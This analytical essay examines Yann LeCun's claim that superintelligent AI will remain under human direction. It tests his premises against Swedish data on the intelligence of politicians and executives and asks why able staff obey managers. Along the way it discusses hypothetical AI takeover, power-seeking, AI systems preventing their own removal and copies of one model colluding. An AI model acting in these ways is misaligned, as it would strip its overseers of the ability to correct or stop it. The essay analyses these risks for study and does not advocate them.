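# Does greater intelligence bring power? The argument that the smartest people rarely rule

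## LeCun's claim and its premises

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, argues that AI systems will one day be more intelligent than people and will still take direction from them. His evidence is mostly about human beings. He observes that the most intelligent people seldom end up in charge, and that presidents, generals and chief executives routinely direct advisers cleverer than they are. He expects people to direct very capable machines in the same way.

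LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). They won it for deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on data and underlies today's AI systems. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the risks of AI. When he made the argument about leaders in 2023, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. He has since founded his own company, AMI Labs.

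LeCun's argument is a response to a fear that Hinton describes in an interview with the American television programme *Firing Line*, which appears in Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Programmers who write ordinary software spell out what the computer is to do. Programmers who build a neural network write instructions for learning, and the network then draws knowledge from the data that they only partly understand. Hinton compares the result to an alien being. He used to think that machines more intelligent than people were ten or twenty years away. After talking with people inside the large technology companies, he thinks they may come within a few years, and he says that nobody knows how to control them. On this view, a system more capable than its makers could escape their control and pursue aims they do not share.

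### What LeCun has said, 2023 to 2026

LeCun made this argument in several Twitter posts in 2023, some of which Harrison Dupré quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. He wrote that political, business and military leaders have staff and advisers who are often smarter than they are, individually or collectively, and that most people have no trouble leading such a group. He asked why anyone should then feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He also claimed that humans, as a social species, evolved inborn drives for dominance or submission, and that "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate."

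The second claim drew angry replies from readers who heard in it an old defence of slavery and colonial rule. LeCun answered that he did not believe in a "natural hierarchical structure", and that the existence of hierarchies in human societies does not make any of them preordained. Harrison Dupré thought he was plainly contradicting himself. His wording does clash, but it is consistent to hold that a species can have an evolved appetite for rank without any of its members being born to rule. LeCun's argument requires only that this appetite exists and varies from person to person, not that anyone deserves to be on top.

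LeCun made the argument most fully in another 2023 post. He wrote that people will remain the "apex species" after AI surpasses them in intelligence. The apex species, in his sense, is the one that sets the overall agenda, whether or not it is the smartest. He called equating intelligence with dominance "the main fallacy" in the debate over existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. He argued that the smartest humans do not dominate the others and are not the ones who most want to. In his view, the wish to dominate comes from life in social groups. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, but orangutans, which he describes as non-social and very intelligent, do not. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* adds two of LeCun's points. AI will not compete with people for the same resources, and survival and reproduction will not be its primary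 goals, because people will choose its goals. His model for AI is a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

"Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023, in remarks that Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* quotes. He argued that if the smartest humans did want to dominate, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither. Gizmodo's writer objected that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity in his lifetime, but accepted that cleverness and ruthlessness are different.

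That December, the magazine Wired asked LeCun what would happen once machines were smarter than people. In the interview, reposted by AIPressRoom as *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*, he said life with AI assistants would be like "working with a staff of super smart people", except that the assistants would not be people. He said machines would not share human motives because their designers would make sure of it. The interviewer raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which takes over the world to make more of them. LeCun replied that only a very stupid engineer would build such a machine without guardrails, and compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

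LeCun returned to the office comparison in March 2025, while speaking with Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, at Nvidia's annual conference. "We're going to be their boss," he said of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones, according to Entrepreneur's *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*. He said each person would have a staff of superintelligent helpers, and he called working with people smarter than himself the greatest thing in the world. He had already written in a May 2024 post that superintelligent AI "will be a diligent problem solver serving us".

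LeCun still held this conclusion in the autumn of 2026, but his public reasons for it had a different emphasis. On 1 October Forlini reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that present systems are not intelligent enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will appear overnight. In November a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, saw the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that LeCun joked that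 an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

These autumn remarks differ from the argument about leaders, which is meant to hold even after AI becomes strong. The claim that AI is too weak to take over stops being true once AI is strong enough, and the claim that progress will be gradual is about speed and doesn't address who ends up in charge. The argument about leaders was still circulating under LeCun's name that month. On 18 November the Chinese channel Web3天空之城 (2026) headed a video about him, *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, with the line that the smartest people often have no wish to rule. That wording is the channel's, so LeCun's own statements of 2023 and 2025 are a firmer basis for judging him.

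### The terms

Much depends on what "smart" means in those statements, and there is no agreed definition. Brock (2026) notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions proposed by experts. Brock also cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, had to be defined at first as whatever intelligence tests test. LeCun's own description, quoted in the headline of the Financial Times' *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, is that "Intelligence really is about learning."

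A slightly broader working definition than that gloss is that *intelligence* is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems across many kinds of task. A newcomer to a city shows it by soon making sense of the bus routes, the tax form and the small print of a lease without help. This ability is broader than what a *cognitive test score*, a person's result on an IQ-type test, measures. Such a score ranks people against one another and has no natural zero, so it cannot show that one person is twice as intelligent as another, let alone how far a machine stands above both.

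*Superhuman AI* is an AI system better than the best people at nearly all mental work. LeCun and others usually call it "superintelligence". A single assistant would qualify if it could draft a contract better than the best lawyer, plan a building better than the best engineer, and outperform the best people in almost every other desk job. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superhuman AI in this sense, because it can only play chess.

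*Power* is the ability to achieve one's aims, even against the wishes of others. Tenants exercise it when they band together and make a reluctant landlord repair the heating. *Office* is a recognised position that carries the right to make decisions, such as president, chief executive or head teacher. It is one of several sources of power, so the person in office does not always have the most. A school secretary who has run the timetable for twenty years may have more say over what happens day to day than the head teacher.

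The *drive to dominate* is a wish to rank above others and direct them, valued for its own sake. An example is a colleague who wants to chair every committee, whatever it is for. LeCun had ability and a prominent title at Meta, but he presents himself as having no wish to run an organisation. While there, he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that he had the best job in the company because nobody reported to him (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*).

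### The argument in five premises

With these terms, LeCun's scattered statements form one chain of reasoning:

1. The smartest people rarely rule.
2. So intelligence does not by itself bring power.
3. Smarter staff take direction from less able leaders, and AI will stand to people as staff.
4. The drive to dominate is evolved and separate from intelligence, and people will build AI without it.
5. What holds among people will hold between people and AI.

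*Conclusion:* superhuman AI will remain under human direction.

Premise 1 is an observation that research on actual leaders can test. Whether premise 2 follows from it is a question of logic, and the answer depends on the exact wording. Suppose a country has one million adults and 100 high offices, and each of the thousand most intelligent adults is ten times as likely as anyone else to hold office. Because that group is only 0.1% of the population, it will fill about one of the 100 offices. The smartest would rarely rule in this country, even though intelligence multiplied a person's chances by ten. Premise 1 therefore supports the claim that intelligence is not enough for power, but not the much stronger claim that intelligence makes no difference to power. Readers can easily take LeCun's phrase about the "main fallacy" to mean the stronger claim.

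The same step also contains a smaller error, a shift from holding office to having power. Premise 1 is easiest to check for people in office, because lists of presidents and chief executives exist. Premise 2 is about power, which people also get through wealth, knowledge, reputation or force. LeCun's test for the apex species is whether it sets the agenda, which is a test of power. Counting who holds office therefore settles the question only if few people set agendas without holding office.

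Premise 3 combines an observation with a forecast. The observation, which is hard to dispute, is that a minister who is not an economist directs economists every working day, and the arrangement is stable. This shows at least that less able people can direct more able ones, which much loose talk about superhuman AI assumes is impossible. The forecast is that AI will be in the economists' position, more able but still taking direction. Human staff do as they are told for reasons that include wages and the law, and the forecast is only as reliable as whatever replaces those reasons in a machine.

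Premise 4 contains three separate claims. The first is that the drive to dominate evolved in species that live in ranked groups. The second is that this drive and intelligence vary independently. LeCun supports it with wolves, which have the drive, and orangutans, which by his account are clever and lack it. If he is right about those animals, they are better evidence than Einstein, because the comparison covers more than one species and shows each trait without the other. The third claim is that people can decide what a machine will want and succeed in making it want that. This is a claim about engineering, so the examples of animals and scientists don't bear on it. Researchers call the match between what an AI system aims at and what the people responsible for it want *alignment*, and LeCun treats it as a design task that competent engineers will complete.

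In the Wired interview, LeCun called his approach to safety "objective-driven AI". The designers give the machine a set of objectives, and it can produce only outputs that satisfy them. Some objectives describe the task, and others are guardrails against dangerous acts. Safety would then come from the structure of the system, whatever the machine had learned from its training data. He also said in December 2023 that no demonstration of the design existed. The engineering part of premise 4 was therefore a research programme when he announced it, so its support differs in kind from the biological support for the other two parts.

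LeCun's engineering claim is also ambiguous. In the Twitter posts he promised machines with a drive to submit, while in the "apex species" post he promised machines without a drive to dominate. Leaving out a drive to dominate is much easier, since even a pocket calculator lacks one, but it offers less protection. A machine with no desire for rank might still ignore an instruction that got in the way of its task. For AI to remain under human direction, as LeCun concludes it will, designers must also build in some disposition to obey.

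LeCun does not state premise 5, but his prediction about superhuman AI depends on it. He uses the human evidence in two ways. The first is to rebut the claim that intelligence always leads to dominance. He doesn't need premise 5 for this, because a single good counterexample is enough, and human society has many. The claim fails even "*within* the human species", as he put it. The second is to predict what superhuman AI will do. This does require premise 5, because it applies a pattern seen with one kind of gap in ability to another kind. A president and a clever adviser belong to the same species and have similar brains and lifespans. Those who fear superhuman AI are talking about a gap that nobody has yet observed between a boss and an employee.

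Premise 5 is also in tension with premise 4. LeCun compares AI to human staff, but he also argues that it will not want to rule because it will be unlike people, with no evolutionary past and no rivals for food or rank. He can hold both premises, but he needs a reason for each decision about which facts about people carry over to AI. If AI lacks human ambition because it has no human history, it may also lack the loyalty, fear of disgrace and need for a salary that keep human advisers subordinate.

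### Ability and motive

The five premises include two independent arguments against the outcome Hinton fears. The first, about ability, is that greater intelligence would not give a machine the means to take control (premises 1 and 2). The second, about motive, is that the machine would not want control (premise 4). LeCun moves freely between the two, often within a sentence, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

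If the claim about ability is false and enough intelligence does bring power, people could still be safe as long as highly capable systems lack the motive to take it. A minister may keep her post for years because the brilliant official who could unseat her doesn't want the job. But safety would then require every developer of a sufficiently capable system to give it the right aims, and nobody could be allowed to build an ambitious one on purpose.

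Suppose the claim about motive is false and some system does come to want authority over people. If intelligence confers little power, that system would be like a clever, ambitious clerk whose colleagues keep voting him down. Humans would still control money, law and physical force, and the system's intelligence would not change that, so its ambition would be a reason for vigilance but hardly for alarm.

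The main strength of LeCun's case is that his conclusion is overturned only if both defences fail. A critic must show both that intelligence greatly helps in getting power, even against opposition, and that machines may acquire unwelcome aims that would lead them to use it that way. However, Premise 4 removes only one reason for seeking power, the desire for rank. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has replied that a machine might seek power merely as a means to some other goal. If so, the motive defence has to cover more than the drive to dominate.

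The Einstein remark mixes the two claims. LeCun reasons that if the smartest people had wanted to dominate, they would have become rich and powerful; they did not, so they did not want to. The argument is valid, but its first step is true only if very intelligent people who want power tend to get it. Someone who thought intelligence useless for gaining power would expect Einstein to have none whatever he wanted, and so could learn nothing about his wishes from his lack of it. The remark therefore supports the claim about motive only if intelligence and ambition together are effective. This is compatible with the modest form of premise 2, that intelligence "by itself" brings no power. But LeCun can then no longer use premise 2 as a second line of defence, because if ambition is the only missing ingredient, a superhuman machine that somehow acquired it would be dangerous.

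LeCun said in Wired that there was "no question" machines would become smarter than people, in years or perhaps in centuries, so pointing out that they may do so does not settle the matter. He is less sure about the date. When asked at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 whether superintelligence was near, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. The five premises assume that the machine already exists, so the date does not affect them.

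LeCun wrote, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that AI will one day surpass people "in all the domains that humans can handle (and more)". Those domains include winning votes, reading a rival, raising money and holding a coalition together. When he observes that the smartest people do not rule, he has physicists in mind, who excel at one family of mental tasks but may be ordinary at the tasks that help a politician rise. The superhuman AI he describes would have the talents of both, so "smartest" has a narrower meaning in premise 1 than in his forecast. He can still answer that skill is not the same as position, and that a machine with every political talent would have no vote, bank account or army unless people gave it one. That answer depends on human institutions and how carefully people run them, and the example of Einstein is not evidence about either.

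## How intelligent political and business leaders are

Few politicians have published an intelligence test result, so in most countries researchers can only guess how intelligent their rulers are. Sweden is the main exception, because its military tested nearly every young man for decades and economists have matched the results with records of who later entered parliament, ran a company or earned a large income. The best evidence on LeCun's first premise, that the smartest people rarely rule, therefore comes mostly from Sweden and almost entirely from men.

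Conscripts sat the test at 18 or 19, before university or a career could affect the result. It covered problem solving, verbal and spatial reasoning and technical understanding. The military placed each man on a scale from 1 to 9, with a 5 for the middle fifth and a 9 for the top 4%. Everyone above an IQ of about 126 got a 9, so the scale could not distinguish a very able man from a genius. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and rated their character, looking at social maturity, persistence and emotional stability.

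### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who stood for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. Test scores were available for the men born from 1951 to 1980. The average man in the population scored 5.1. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The MPs' average was 0.84 standard deviations above the population's. A standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, equals 15 points on the IQ scale, where the average is 100, so the average male MP would have an IQ of about 113.

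Most of the gap in test scores between elected politicians and the general population does not come from family background. Well-off families might raise both their children's scores and their chances of being elected, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings. The gap was still 70% as large. Parties also appear to promote more able candidates. The candidate at the top of a party's list scores higher on average than the candidates in any lower place, and the pattern seems stronger where elections are close.

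The same researchers compared politicians with other professions in 2011. These are the average scores, on the nine-point scales, for men:

| Group | Cognitive test score | Leadership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
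| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

These figures fit LeCun's picture of leaders with cleverer advisers. Economists score higher than the politicians they might advise, and doctors score highest. But the gaps are small. The average economist is 0.6 points ahead of the average MP, or about five IQ points, so many MPs must score higher than many economists. LeCun says that less intelligent people manage more intelligent ones every day, but the difference between them is usually about this size.

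The economists score well below the MPs in the leadership column. These ratings need some caution, because the military gave them only to men who scored at least 5 on the written test, and the interviewer saw the test result beforehand. The leadership rating therefore partly measures the same ability as the test. But it correlates only 0.34 with the test score in the population, so the interviewers must also have judged something else.

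In Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish politicians, test scores rise steadily with the level of office, from local to national. Their conclusion that ability rises steadily with political power is a little too neat. They report that people commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary MP, since municipalities run the schools, child care and care of the elderly, yet mayors score lower than MPs. Sweden may also differ from other places. Swedish parties choose and rank their candidates after seeing them at work for years. In a presidential election, millions of strangers choose one person, and this may reward different qualities.

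### Chief executives and high earners

The pattern is similar in business. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the conscription records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. Heads of small companies scored about half a standard deviation above the average man in intelligence. The median head of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of men, or an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of these heads were in the top 5% of men.

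Estimates from the United States are higher. Adams and colleagues cite one by the psychologist Jonathan Wai, who calculated that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended a university whose entrance scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. Fortune 500 firms are larger on average than the Swedish ones, which may explain part of the difference. But Wai inferred ability from the university attended, and admission can also reflect money, schooling and family connections. The Swedish figures deserve more weight because the military measured the men's ability directly.

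The psychologist's interview rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the test score did. When Adams and colleagues combined three traits to make this prediction, the interview rating carried 58% of the weight, the test score 31% and height 12%. By those weights, an extra centimetre of height counted for nearly as much as one IQ point. The median head of a large company ranked above 95% of men on this combined measure, compared with 83% on the test score alone.

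That difference matters for LeCun's argument because his bosses look fairly ordinary if ability means only reasoning on paper, but much more exceptional if it also includes persistence, calm under stress and ease with people. The AI he forecasts would surpass people in these respects too.

Most people with a favourable mix of traits do not reach the top job. More than 60,000 of the men in the data had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. About 18,000 of them had management careers, and 3,610 of those ran smaller companies. For each man who headed a large company, more than a hundred men with a better combination than that median worked lower down in management.

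Money is another source of power. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off about one standard deviation above the average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), scores were also unrelated to differences in prestige between top occupations such as doctor, judge, professor and member of parliament. The researchers suspect that luck and social background play a role, though University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that they measured only cognitive skills and that other abilities might explain high pay better.

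The plateau found in Sweden has not appeared in Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023) ran the same kind of analysis on Finnish conscripts in a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, and found that the curve became steeper near the top. Among the highest-earning 1% of Finnish men, 29% had the top test score, while in Sweden the share of top scorers drops sharply among the highest earners. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway and found the steeper slope in both countries, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In his draft, Terviö calls the contrast with Sweden a mystery. Until someone explains it, the Swedish plateau is a poor basis for general claims that greater intelligence stops bringing higher earnings at the top.

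Findings from the three countries are more consistent on how intelligent top earners are than on the shape of the curve. The Swedish plateau is about one standard deviation above the average man, and the top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway score about one standard deviation above the median earner. In Finland and Norway, almost no men with the lowest scores are top earners, while some men with high scores earn very little. High intelligence therefore seems necessary for top earnings in those two countries, but not sufficient.

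### Leaders too far above their group

Studies of leadership in general also find a modest link with intelligence. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.27, which they considered much lower than earlier researchers had believed. At that level, differences in intelligence account for about 7% of the differences in leadership.

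The figure of 0.27 includes a correction for *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when the people studied differ little on the trait. Height is a poor predictor of who scores most in professional basketball, because nearly all the players are tall. Similarly, if companies chose managers partly for their intelligence, a study of those managers will understate how much intelligence contributes. The corrected figure estimates the correlation across the ordinary human range, not across a range that includes superhuman AI.

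The link could also look weak because it isn't a straight line. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a leader can be too clever for the group. Followers have to understand their leader, and Simonton assumed that they can keep up with someone at most one standard deviation more intelligent than they are. People cleverer than the leader are potential critics. In his model, the best level of intelligence for a leader balances having many followers who can keep up against having few critics.

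Suppose a leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The people who are less able than the leader but can still keep up make up Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) of the group, and the critics make up 1 − Φ(z). Subtracting the critics from the followers leaves 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1, which is largest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The ideal leader is therefore about 18 IQ points above the group's average. This result is not very sensitive to Simonton's assumption that followers can keep up with a leader up to one standard deviation above them. If the limit were two standard deviations, the ideal would rise only to about 1.35.

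Antonakis, House and Simonton tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most from seven multinational companies, in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). Many of the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test, and about eight colleagues, mainly subordinates, anonymously rated each manager's leadership. The ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124, based on the researchers' estimate that the staff's average IQ was about 106. The difference between the predicted and observed peaks was within the margin of error.

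This is suggestive, but the evidence for the downward part of the curve is thin. Antonakis and colleagues had complete data for only 171 managers, whose average IQ was about 111. The scores roughly followed a normal curve, which implies that only a dozen or so managers were above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so a relationship that flattened out could have produced much the same result. And they measured how colleagues saw the managers, not what the managers achieved. They acknowledge this last point, and they expect the best IQ for a chief executive to be much higher.

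Simonton's proposed mechanism is more useful for LeCun's argument than the number. In Simonton's theory, very clever people lose influence because others can't follow them, and he assumes they don't simplify what they say. This is a real obstacle for some brilliant people, but it would be much less of one for somebody who was also good at explaining.

### How intelligence can help while the smartest rarely rule

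Adding a correlation makes the earlier example of the country with 100 high offices more realistic. Suppose that test scores correlate 0.3 with an index of political success, which combines everything that helps people reach the top, including charm, connections and luck. Suppose also that both are normally distributed, and that the 1 in 100,000 people who rank highest on the index rule the country.

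A person must be at least 4.26 standard deviations above average on the index to be in that group, and its members average 4.48. Multiplying 4.48 by the correlation of 0.3 gives their average test score, 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 120. These rulers are clearly brighter on average than the public, but any large city has thousands of people with higher IQs than that.

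Someone with an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above average, so their expected place on the index is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. Individuals vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. To reach 4.26, the person has to be 3.2 of these standard deviations above the expectation, which has a chance of about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. For a person of average intelligence, the chance is about 1 in 260,000. The person with an IQ of 160 will therefore almost certainly never rule, despite being about 170 times likelier to do so than the person of average intelligence.

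A country with ten million adults would have 100 rulers and about 320 people with an IQ of 160 or more. On these assumptions, there is roughly a three in four chance that none of the 320 would be a ruler. The rulers would cluster around IQ 120, because far more people have an IQ near 120 than near 160. Someone who looked only at the rulers might wrongly conclude from the absence of the cleverest people that intelligence was no use in politics, or from the cluster that 120 was the ideal IQ for a politician.

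The Swedish data provide a rough check on the correlation of 0.3. Sweden has 349 members of parliament and about seven million adults, so an MP is about one person in 20,000. If MPs were the top 1 in 20,000 on an index of political success, their average score of 0.84 standard deviations above the population average would imply a correlation of about 0.2. The same calculation for the heads of Sweden's large companies, about 150 of the 1.3 million men, gives a correlation of about 0.24. So 0.3 is a little high. With a correlation of 0.2, rulers in the example would have an average IQ of about 113, and a person with an IQ of 160 would have a 0.02% chance of ruling, about 30 times that of an average person.

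All the figures for IQ 160 are extrapolations, because the Swedish scale doesn't distinguish between men above about 126. They assume that each extra IQ point helps as much as the last. With a correlation of 0.3, if intelligence stopped helping at 120, a more pessimistic assumption than even Antonakis and colleagues' ratings require for top jobs, the person at 160 would have only six or seven times the average person's chance. That is still an advantage, but it would give little support to LeCun's opponents.

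Antonakis and colleagues re-analysed Simonton's data on 41 US presidents and report a correlation of 0.55 between a president's estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of his performance. They argue that voters cannot have been selecting presidents for intelligence, because the presidents would then have been too similar in intelligence for such a correlation to appear. But selection for intelligence can leave rulers almost as varied in intelligence as the whole population. In the example above, intelligence multiplies a person's chances of ruling many times over, yet the rulers' IQs still have a standard deviation of 14.3 points, against 15 in the whole population.

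The correlation of 0.55 is shaky. The IQs quoted for past presidents are mostly researchers' estimates from biographical material, not test results, and a biographer who knows that a presidency went well may be readier to call the man brilliant. That bias would raise the correlation even if intelligence made no difference. Antonakis and colleagues also raise the figure to 0.69 by assuming that both measures are 80% reliable, which corrects for random error but not for a shared bias. They also report that the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. This would support LeCun's view, but with only 41 men and estimated scores, it is weak evidence.

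### Einstein, and power without office

LeCun's example, Einstein, never held political office, which supports premise 1. It is harder to judge whether he lacked power, as LeCun says he did.

In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful new bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, an early step towards the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Few senators could have claimed as much influence on the century. Szilard had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might work, but he needed Einstein's signature to get the letter read. Einstein's intelligence had made him famous enough for a president to recognise his name.

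However, Einstein could not get his way unless he persuaded others. Roosevelt was free to disregard the letter. After the war, Einstein used the same fame to campaign for a world government that would control nuclear weapons, and the governments concerned ignored him.

In November 1952, Israel offered Einstein its presidency, a largely ceremonial post but the highest office in the state. He declined, saying he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people and carry out official duties. This complicates LeCun's use of him as an example, because turning down an office doesn't show that intelligence can't win one. His stated reason also fits the Swedish findings, since it suggests someone who would do well on the test but poorly in the interview.

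Einstein's case alone cannot settle a question about a whole population, and LeCun chose him because he was famous for something other than ruling. Choosing Napoleon or Lenin would have given a different impression. Einstein does show that a list of office-holders misses some of the influence of very intelligent people. Invention probably accounts for more of that missing influence than cases like his. Terviö cites research in which about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. The people who developed the transistor or the contraceptive pill changed more lives than most ministers do, though they had no authority to make anyone use their inventions.

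### Ability or lack of interest

Einstein's refusal raises a doubt about all the figures in this section, because they count people who never tried to reach the top the same way as people who tried and failed. Suppose that out of 1,000 very intelligent people, 10 stand for office and 5 win, while out of 1,000 average people, 20 stand and 2 win. The intelligent group holds two and a half times as many offices, but its candidates were five times as likely to win. If clever people are less interested in office, the figures understate how much intelligence helps people who want it.

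The evidence suggests that able people compare leadership with their other options and often prefer the others. In Adams and colleagues' data, two-thirds of the men whose traits beat those of the median large-company boss did not have management careers. Many were engineers, doctors or IT specialists. In Sweden, politicians at the top of their parties' lists are more able in municipalities that pay the mayor well relative to local earnings. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that politics attracts a less select group from occupations in which pay rises steeply with age, where a political career means giving up more income.

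Lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. Everyone on a Swedish party list has shown at least some wish for office, yet the winners outscored the losers by 0.4 points, and mayors and MPs scored higher still. The comparison is imperfect because some of the losers were probably filling up the bottom of a list as a favour to the party. Adams and colleagues point to the 18,000 well-qualified managers who never ran a large company in the period, and conclude that preferences alone don't explain this. Their data don't include the jobs these men applied for, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were content to stay where they were.

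The interview rating predicts who becomes a chief executive nearly twice as well as the written test does, but it makes the two explanations harder to separate. Psychologists gave higher marks to conscripts who seemed willing to take responsibility and who showed initiative, so a man with a high rating may be good at leading, keen to lead, or both. The ratings cannot show whether some of that keenness is a drive to dominate, as LeCun would expect.

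The more the pattern is due to interest, the more it supports LeCun's defence about motive rather than his defence about ability. The Swedish results suggest that both interest and ability play a part, but nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes.

Premise 1 holds up well against this evidence. The smartest people rarely rule, and one adult in five or six would outscore the typical leader on a cognitive test. LeCun could add that leaders' advisers are often among those who would outscore them. But he could not say that leaders are of ordinary intelligence, because every group of Swedish office-holders and chief executives scores above average, and the more senior groups generally score higher than the junior ones.

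Premise 2 is true only in its modest form, that intelligence does not bring power by itself. Tens of thousands of Swedes have the traits of a large-company boss but never become one. Intelligence does improve a person's chances, perhaps by a factor of thirty or more at the extreme, and the figures probably understate how much it helps those who want power. The stronger reading, that intelligence and power are unrelated, is false even among people, who differ from one another in intelligence far less than LeCun expects future machines to differ from all of them.

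## Why able staff take direction from less able managers

LeCun's third premise is that AI systems would take direction as able staff do. Whether that is true depends on why the staff do it, and only some of their reasons would apply to a machine.

### What keeps the manager in charge

A hospital director with no medical training can direct a surgeon who could outthink her on most subjects because she has legal authority. Her signature commits the hospital's money, and the bank, the suppliers and the staff treat her decisions as the hospital's own. She would have the same advantage over an AI system. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a standard summary of American law treats computer programs, at least "at present", as instruments of the people who use them and not as agents. Under this rule, a system that ran the operating schedule would have no legal claim to the director's job.

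Courts and police back that authority. A surgeon who moved the hospital's money into his own account would risk prison and his licence. An AI system has no liberty or savings to lose, and *Governing AI Agents* says it is unclear how anyone could impose a fine or social disapproval on one. Courts can still punish the people around it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal who carelessly fails to supervise an agent may have to pay for the harm it does. That liability gives the hospital a good reason to watch its AI system but does not deter the system itself.

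The threat of dismissal works only if a hospital can manage without the employee. A hospital that dismisses one surgeon can hire another. The power to dismiss looks stronger over software, which is owed no notice period, but after fifteen years of relying on AI, the hospital may have nobody left who knows the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think machines will take over, even before the machines are ready. Dismissing an AI also requires that it cannot or will not prevent its own removal.

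The surgeon works partly for his salary, and AI systems receive none. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, doubt that this matters much, because an AI system might work for something else it needs, such as computing time. In practice, developers train their systems to do what people ask rather than bargain with them. If the training works, it is better than any wage, because a paid surgeon still has wishes of his own. If it only partly works, the hospital must find out what the system wants before offering it anything.

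Rivalry among staff also protects the director. A surgeon who wanted to push her out would need allies, who could refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 90% chance of going along quietly. The chance that all 20 do so is only about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice rather than decide independently, so the chance could be close to 90%. This similarity can also help, because if one copy is trustworthy, the others probably are too.

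A surgeon who expects to work for another twenty years needs a good reputation. A single copy of an AI model has no career, but its developer will lose customers if its products misbehave, so the developer has a strong reason to fix problems that customers can see. Reputation matters less to anyone who will soon stop needing other people's trust. Carlier and Davidson similarly argue that AI systems too powerful for the police and army to restrain would have little to gain from staying on good terms with their human principals.

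The surgeon cooperates largely because he thinks the person appointed to run the hospital should run it, and he would be ashamed to undermine her, quite apart from any threats or rewards. Training can give an AI system similar dispositions, and LeCun is counting on something like this. But people get their sense of what is proper from an upbringing that has worked tolerably well on billions of people. Developers have far less experience of which dispositions survive when a system becomes more capable or meets a situation unlike its training.

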